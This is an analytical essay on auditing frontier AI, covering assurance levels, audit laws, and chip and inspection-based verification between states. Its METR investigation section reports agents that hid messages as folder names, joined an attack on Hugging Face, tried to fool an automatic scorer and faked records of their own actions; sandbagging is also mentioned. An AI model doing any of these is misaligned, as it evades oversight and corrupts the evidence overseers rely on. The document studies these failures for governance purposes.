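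As with the accident-free plant described earlier, a test record with no failures is only limited evidence that a safeguard works. If 3,000 independent attempts to get past it all fail, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Criminals might make 100,000 attempts, and at a rate of one in 1,000, about 100 would succeed. They would also try methods the testers had not thought of.

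Auditors can refute the claim that a safeguard works by finding one reliable jailbreak, but they can't prove it, no matter how many of their attacks fail.

### Claims about rivals and shared gains

To check the six-month lead, auditors could give the same tests to the best models that companies in each country have released. They would learn little about a model the rival was keeping secret. Auditors with security clearance could check whether officials had quoted their intelligence reports accurately, but probably not whether the reports were right. Even a confirmed lead would not show that the rival would build the system if the state of origin stopped.

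The claim that others will benefit combines present facts with promises about the future. On 11 June 2026 auditors could have correctly certified that hospitals abroad had access to Fable 5, but the hospitals lost it the next day. A licence that already lets a Kenyan factory make a medicine is better evidence than a minister's speech, because a government would find the licence harder to take back. The claim would also be true if a project helped Britain and Japan but did nothing for Kenya, so auditors should report the expected gains for each country.

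### Whether the gains outweigh the danger

Auditors can check whether the government stated how much weight it gave foreigners relative to citizens, whether it counted foreign losses, and whether its conclusion follows from its own figures. No test could show that a foreigner should count half as much as a citizen, or exactly as much, so auditors who certified either weight would be giving a moral opinion. Their expertise in cybersecurity would not make that opinion better than anyone else's.

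If officials don't state a weight, auditors may be able to work it out. For example, officials who valued lives by income, as in the earlier calculation from Jones's figures, would give someone living on $1,000 a year a weight of 0.018, even if they claimed to count everyone equally.

A government can leave out foreign losses without meaning to. It might count income from foreign customers as a gain, because the money reaches its own economy, but omit the damage to those customers if criminals misuse the system. Auditors would notice this by comparing who is included in the gains with who is included in the losses.

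Auditors can also test the conclusion. In the earlier invented project, the state of origin would gain 80 and everyone else 20 if it succeeded, but they would lose 400 and 9,600 respectively in a catastrophe. At a risk of 0.8%, the project passes at any foreign weight from 0 to 1. At the auditors' figure of 2.4%, it passes only if the weight is below about 0.32. The auditors could publish this result without endorsing any weight. Kenyans would then know that the government of the state of origin could approve the project only by counting them for less than a third as much as its own citizens.

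The woman in the exposed state objected that the project risked her life for other people's medicine. Auditors could confirm that the project lowers her life expectancy and raises that of people in the state of origin, but even a correct sum of the gains and losses would not let them decide whether her objection should stop the project.

### How auditors examine a company

In practice, outside assessors examine AI companies, not governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this work as based on public information and products. A company that gives assessors more access usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish.

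What assessors can find out depends first on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send it requests and read its answers, as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works inside, and white-box access adds a full one. Even with black-box access, assessors need to be able to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Otherwise, when a model doesn't help with an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked it.

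Auditors then run capability tests, for example by asking the model to write code that exploits a software flaw. A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so in more thorough audits they also look for signs of this inside the model. They may repeat some of the company's tests to find out whether it published only the favourable results. They should also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

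Test results are only part of an argument that a system is safe. A safety case, which engineers also write for aircraft and nuclear plants, sets out the whole argument with evidence for each step. If a company wants to test how well its agents can hack, its safety case might claim that the agents can't reach the internet, that they can't communicate with one another, and that staff would notice if either claim were false. Auditors can look for the weakest of these claims and try to disprove it. But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so auditors also have to look for dangers the writers missed.

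Brundage and colleagues would let auditors give a full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter or redacted version. They also want each finding to expire when the conditions behind it change, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public example of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. It examined one incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it was narrower than an audit. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and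 August.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and could leave messages there as folder names. The company had already found that agents could take over the store, so it paused some tests and switched to a wiped copy on 6 July. Two days later, agents were leaving messages in the new copy. If auditors had asked on 7 July whether the problem was fixed, they might well have heard that it was.

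About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit limited to public products would have missed most of them.

The investigators also found a different motive from the one in earlier reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had impossible tasks. They believed the scorer would check the record of their work for cheating, although OpenAI's scorer did not do this.

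These conclusions rest on good evidence. The investigators read or searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. On their first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out this limitation, the company gave them a much larger set. To check whether it was complete, they took 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

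However, at least 7% of the records contained steps that agents had faked, for example by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they couldn't rule out better ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the copy they used had misled them.

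OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were good enough. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. The investigators had no mandate to check this claim, which is the kind that outsiders most need checked.

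The agreed scope also excluded how far the attackers got into Hugging Face's systems. People around the world store models and data there, but the investigation does not assess the harm they may have suffered.

METR and Redwood took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence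 that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has.

That is a fair demand. The investigators gave a convincing account of what the agents did, but OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and which dates it would cover.

### Levels of assurance

Because audits can differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's result. A higher level means that the auditors have better grounds for their conclusion, whether they find the company safe or unsafe.

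| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| 2. Moderate | Several months; gray-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Problems in anything they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
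| 3. High | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips themselves | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the second for the leading companies. The METR investigation is hard to place on this scale. Its length and scope suggest the first level, but the records of the agents' reasoning gave METR a closer view than most short audits would.

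The second level would probably be too low for checking the government's sentence about risk and safeguards. Auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, but a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to deceive them. Even a perfect audit at the fourth level would mainly establish what the company had built and whether it had followed its own rules. The auditors would still have to guess how many people will try to misuse the system.

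Cost is not a good reason to accept a less thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and about $1 million or more at the second, and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A first-level audit would cost about as much as one day of OpenAI's review of its own agents. Auditors still lack some of the technology they would need for the highest levels, such as reliable ways to prove what a company has used its chips for.

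### What laws and pledges require

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI companies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and to assess its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires these audits.

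According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors under SB 315 must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before final passage, lets the company require auditors to read these materials on its premises and take no copies. The company can't make the auditors' pay depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

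The auditor mainly checks whether the company has written a suitable safety plan and followed it. A company that set a high limit on acceptable risk and kept to it could pass. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the limit is fair to the people exposed to the risk.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a California law that requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to join a public register from 2029. Auditors must not have a financial interest in the company or check their own work, and their reports must describe any important evidence they could not get. An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bans this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to be lenient.

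A companion law, SB 813, sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems, according to CIO Dive. MLex (2026) described the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

A company might also volunteer for an audit in return for legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify companies that meet a higher standard of care. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models. That would encourage companies to accept audits, but a foreign hospital could lose one of its few remedies after an attack, which is to sue the developer in an American court.

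The European Commission has stronger powers than Illinois over who checks a model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. If these are not enough, a company can't avoid a critical examiner by hiring a friendlier one, because the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.

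The Associated Press reported that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and a board committee as well as the external auditor mentioned earlier. That same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. These evaluators could see internal models that no outsider would otherwise test. But a company can withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

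| Arrangement | Is a check compulsory? | Who does it? | Must anyone assess harm abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | An auditor the company hires | Large disasters abroad appear to count, but nobody has to assess them separately |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | A registered auditor | Only if another state law requires it |
| EU AI Act | If the Commission uses its powers | The Commission or experts it appoints | Harm in the EU from foreign models, but not harm elsewhere |
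| White House accord | No | An external auditor the company hires | No such duty reported |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | No | Outside evaluators inside the company | No such duty reported |

None of these arrangements requires anyone to assess the harm to every exposed state. The Illinois bill comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, without specifying where. Fifty-one deaths in Nairobi would count as much as fifty-one in Chicago. But the company would not have to say how much of the risk fell on Kenya, and smaller incidents like the Medicare breach would not meet the threshold.

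The EU requires companies, wherever they are based, to assess serious risks "at Union level". An American company must therefore consider what its model could do to people in France. But it can satisfy the EU without considering what the model could do to people in Kenya, which has no comparable law.

The Illinois bill also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. All five arrangements check companies, so none provides an auditor for the government's own claims about a rival's progress, the sharing of gains or the value of foreign lives. In the United States, the GAO could do part of this work. It has already compared the government's worldwide and domestic estimates of climate damage. It could do the same for an AI project only if officials had written down their calculation and let it see the figures.

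## Whether other states could trust the audit

Suppose OpenAI hires an American firm to audit Astra, and the auditors report that its safeguards are adequate. A Kenyan official who reads the report should ask how likely the auditors would be to report the same thing if the safeguards were poor.

Say she initially thinks there is a 50% chance they are adequate. A strict auditor might pass 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, so a pass should raise her confidence to about 82% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)). An auditor who hopes OpenAI will hire it again might pass 95% of good systems and 80% of bad ones. A pass from that auditor should raise her confidence to only about 54%, even if every test in the report is genuine.

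She would learn much more from a fail by the lenient auditor, because it would mean an 80% chance that the safeguards were bad. Foreigners can therefore usually believe bad news from the state of origin. People in Nairobi didn't need a second opinion when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber danger, but they do need one when OpenAI or the US government says a system is safe.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared the agency's nuclear inspections to a lift company's regular checks. He said a notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible.

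### Five tests of independence

An exposed state can judge an auditor by who appoints it, who pays it, who decides what it sees, who can change or block its report, and which country its staff come from. Nationality matters because it often determines which government can order an auditor to keep quiet, but it is the crudest of these tests. METR, an American organisation, published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, and a Kenyan auditor who wanted a job at OpenAI might not have done so.

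| Test | Private auditor | National AI security institute | Joint team from several institutes | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company chooses it | Its own government | Each government chooses its members | A board of member states |
| Funding | The company | One government | Several governments | All member states |
| Access | By contract or domestic law | By law or agreement at home, by permission abroad | By permission, though refusing several allies is awkward | By treaty, if the state of origin has joined |
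| Right to publish | The company can often redact | Its government can keep results secret | Each member can dissent, if the terms allow it | Member states decide how much to release |
| Nationality | Usually the state of origin | One country | Several countries, mostly rich ones | Many countries, though a host may reject individuals |

The private auditor does worst. Even under the Illinois law, the company picks the auditor and can pick another one the next year.

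A national institute in the state of origin doesn't need the company's money, but it works for a government that wants the company to succeed. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They add that China has no central body of this kind.

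The British institute is more independent of American companies, but it relies on Washington for access to their models, which gives its testers a reason to be tactful about what they find. When the White House asked companies not to share unreleased models with it, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied successfully for a reversal. When a reporter asked whether the new access would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

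A joint team would be harder to silence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that international oversight could grow out of the network that government AI institutes have begun to form. Kenya was a founding member of that network. If three institutes inspected a system together, and each had an even chance of speaking up about a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would do so is 87.5%. This assumes that each institute decides independently, but a threat from Washington to end their access might silence all three at once. The institutes could weaken such a threat by agreeing beforehand to announce any loss of access.

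An international inspectorate does best on most of the tests, but none exists for AI. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report.az, 2026) reports that in October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. An inspectorate's independence would depend on its board. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and suggest that a similar rule for AI might persuade leading states to join. Such a rule would also let the states under inspection help supervise the inspectors.

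### What nuclear inspectors count, and what they missed

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the IAEA. Inspectors compare each plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect in time if a state has diverted a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

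Iraq had joined the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. The material Iraq had declared was there. But in other buildings at the centre, which Iraq had not declared and the inspectors did not enter, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

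The IAEA then began looking for what states had left out. Its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and states had to report new plants at the design stage. Inspectors started wiping surfaces to check for tiny traces of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol. It requires a state to declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to admit inspectors to more places, often at a day's notice. But it binds only the states that accept it.

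An AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres could make the mistake the IAEA made at Tuwaitha. Its job would also be harder because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays about the same. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, the two states best able to refuse inspection.

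### How states could check on each other

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so even excellent inspections of known sites achieve little if hidden sites are easy to build.

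Inspectors could check for hidden sites by accounting for AI chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million existing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is also traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even if inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

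Satellites can help find the buildings. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state made an effort to hide a site, outsiders couldn't rule out one with as many as 100,000 chips.

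Inspectors inside a known data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and look for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If a site declared 10,000 chips but drew enough power for 12,000, its owner would have to explain the difference. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, a 5% error in the estimate could hide 5,000 undeclared chips.

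Inspectors would also want to know what the chips had been doing. During a training run, a company can save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a computer they trust, and see whether they get the second copy. If they do, that part of the record is probably genuine. But Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such a check is an unsolved problem.

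Some of the simplest methods rely on people. A hidden training project needs staff, and inspectors can interview them or protect those who report violations. Baker and colleagues think states could start doing this with relatively little preparation, though it might fail if only a few loyal people knew about the project.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chip sales | Who owns most AI chips | In use, with large gaps |
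| Satellite images | Large data centres that nobody has tried to hide | In use |
| Outside tests of a model | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | In use, where the company and its government agree |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Cheating that staff know about | Could start soon |
| Chip counts and power readings on site | Whether a site holds the chips its owner declared | Basic versions could start soon, if states admitted inspectors |
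| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared training produced the model | Proposed |
| Monitoring devices on chips or networks | What the chips ran, without revealing the model | Proposed |

These methods cover large projects, but a criminal with a stolen copy of a trained model might need only a few chips to use it. Verification also shows only whether a state has followed a rule. If the United States and China agreed on a limit that was too high, both could prove they were complying and still put Kenyans in danger.

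### Openness against secrecy

To check a training run thoroughly, inspectors would need to see the model, the data and the code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. If the model had military uses, they might also learn what a state's weapons could do or how to defeat them. Tests for biological danger involve information that could help an attacker. These worries have a precedent, since Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

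Arms inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem by measuring only what they needed to know. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the similar SS-25, which carried one. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes, inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening the missile or studying its design. There is no comparable measurement for whether an AI model is dangerous.

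Rivals can also check each other's equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The host could inspect the plane first to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own plane. The United States and Russia have left the treaty. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods are a suitable subject for rivals to research together, as American and Soviet scientists did with methods for measuring nuclear tests.

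For AI, one proposal is to run the checks in a sealed part of the chip, which would confirm what program had run without revealing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this still needs research before regulators can rely on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device that both sides could trust, which would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. The device is only an outline design so far.

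*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes a blunter approach by requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work. This would give companies a strong reason to help the inspectors, but no state with a leading AI industry is likely to sign the treaty soon.

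Until the devices exist, inspectors can work on the company's premises and leave without copies of the model, as auditors under the Illinois law may have to. This protects the secrets fairly well, but readers abroad have to take the inspectors' word for what they saw, so it matters more who the inspectors are.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a state had adopted the agreed safety rules and could enforce them. The state's own regulator would inspect the companies, so foreign inspectors would not enter them.

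Air travel already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its aviation industry. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. A Kenyan passenger can therefore have some confidence in a foreign airline without anyone from Kenya inspecting its planes.

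Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to write these restrictions into its law, so enforcement would not depend on governments being willing each time to punish a powerful neighbour. A poor state that couldn't afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

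This approach protects secrets well, but it gives an exposed state less direct evidence. A certificate would show that American regulators were competent in general, not that they had judged Astra correctly. The regulators would also work for the side that gains. Aviation regulators have the same conflict of interest, but plane crashes soon expose a bad regulator, while an AI regulator that accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe would most likely have a perfect record.

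The United States would probably fail the first audit, because its checks before release are voluntary. Other states would then have to cut themselves off from the leading AI companies or admit that the rule didn't apply to Americans. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left it.

### The American objection

Opponents of a world body have better arguments than Trump's complaint about "globalist" control. Such a body could give Chinese officials a vote on what American companies may build, and its inspectors could take secrets back to their own countries. It might also restrict the United States, where journalists and courts would expose cheating, while China cheated unnoticed.

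The first worry is about a body with the power to forbid projects, but inspectors who only reported facts would leave that decision to the US government. The worry about secrets is more serious, but the United States could address much of it by keeping the inspectors on company premises and excluding military systems, as it already excludes military sites from nuclear inspection. The last worry is an argument for verification, because without it Americans can't tell whether China is cheating either.

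The United States also bans other countries' airlines when those countries supervise them poorly, so it expects others to accept the kind of judgement that it rejects for itself. Its government does accept some oversight of AI. In October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), although Lee and Hedlin point out that the task force can't enforce this by itself.

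None of these replies forces Washington to agree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Other states could still use their markets as leverage, as Macron suggested. LaForge and Orr have proposed that EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). But the most capable models are often unreleased, so the condition would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) urges Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility into such models.

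### The least that would be enough

An exposed state could have good reason to believe some findings without a treaty or a world body. It would need at least a joint team that included inspectors chosen by the exposed states themselves. Kenya would not need its own expert on every team. A group of states without frontier AI companies could, for example, fill two of six places and share the results. They could also hire specialists from a country they trusted. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could offer verification to others. The Medicare breach showed that Australia has a stake of its own.

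The inspectors' money would have to be in a separate account before the work began, so that nobody could cut it off after an unwelcome finding. The inspectors, not the company, would choose which records to read. They would need to test the versions of the model in use, including internal ones, with filters on and off. The state of origin could remove the details of a working attack from the report, but not the conclusion, any inspector's dissent or the list of what the state had refused to show.

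Such a team could verify that a safeguard had held against 3,000 attacks, or that no agent in the records it checked had left its test network. It could not find a hidden data centre or judge an intelligence report about China, so the exposed states would have little more reason to believe claims about either. If the state of origin refused even this inspection, they should give its promises of safety as little weight as a pass from the lenient auditor.
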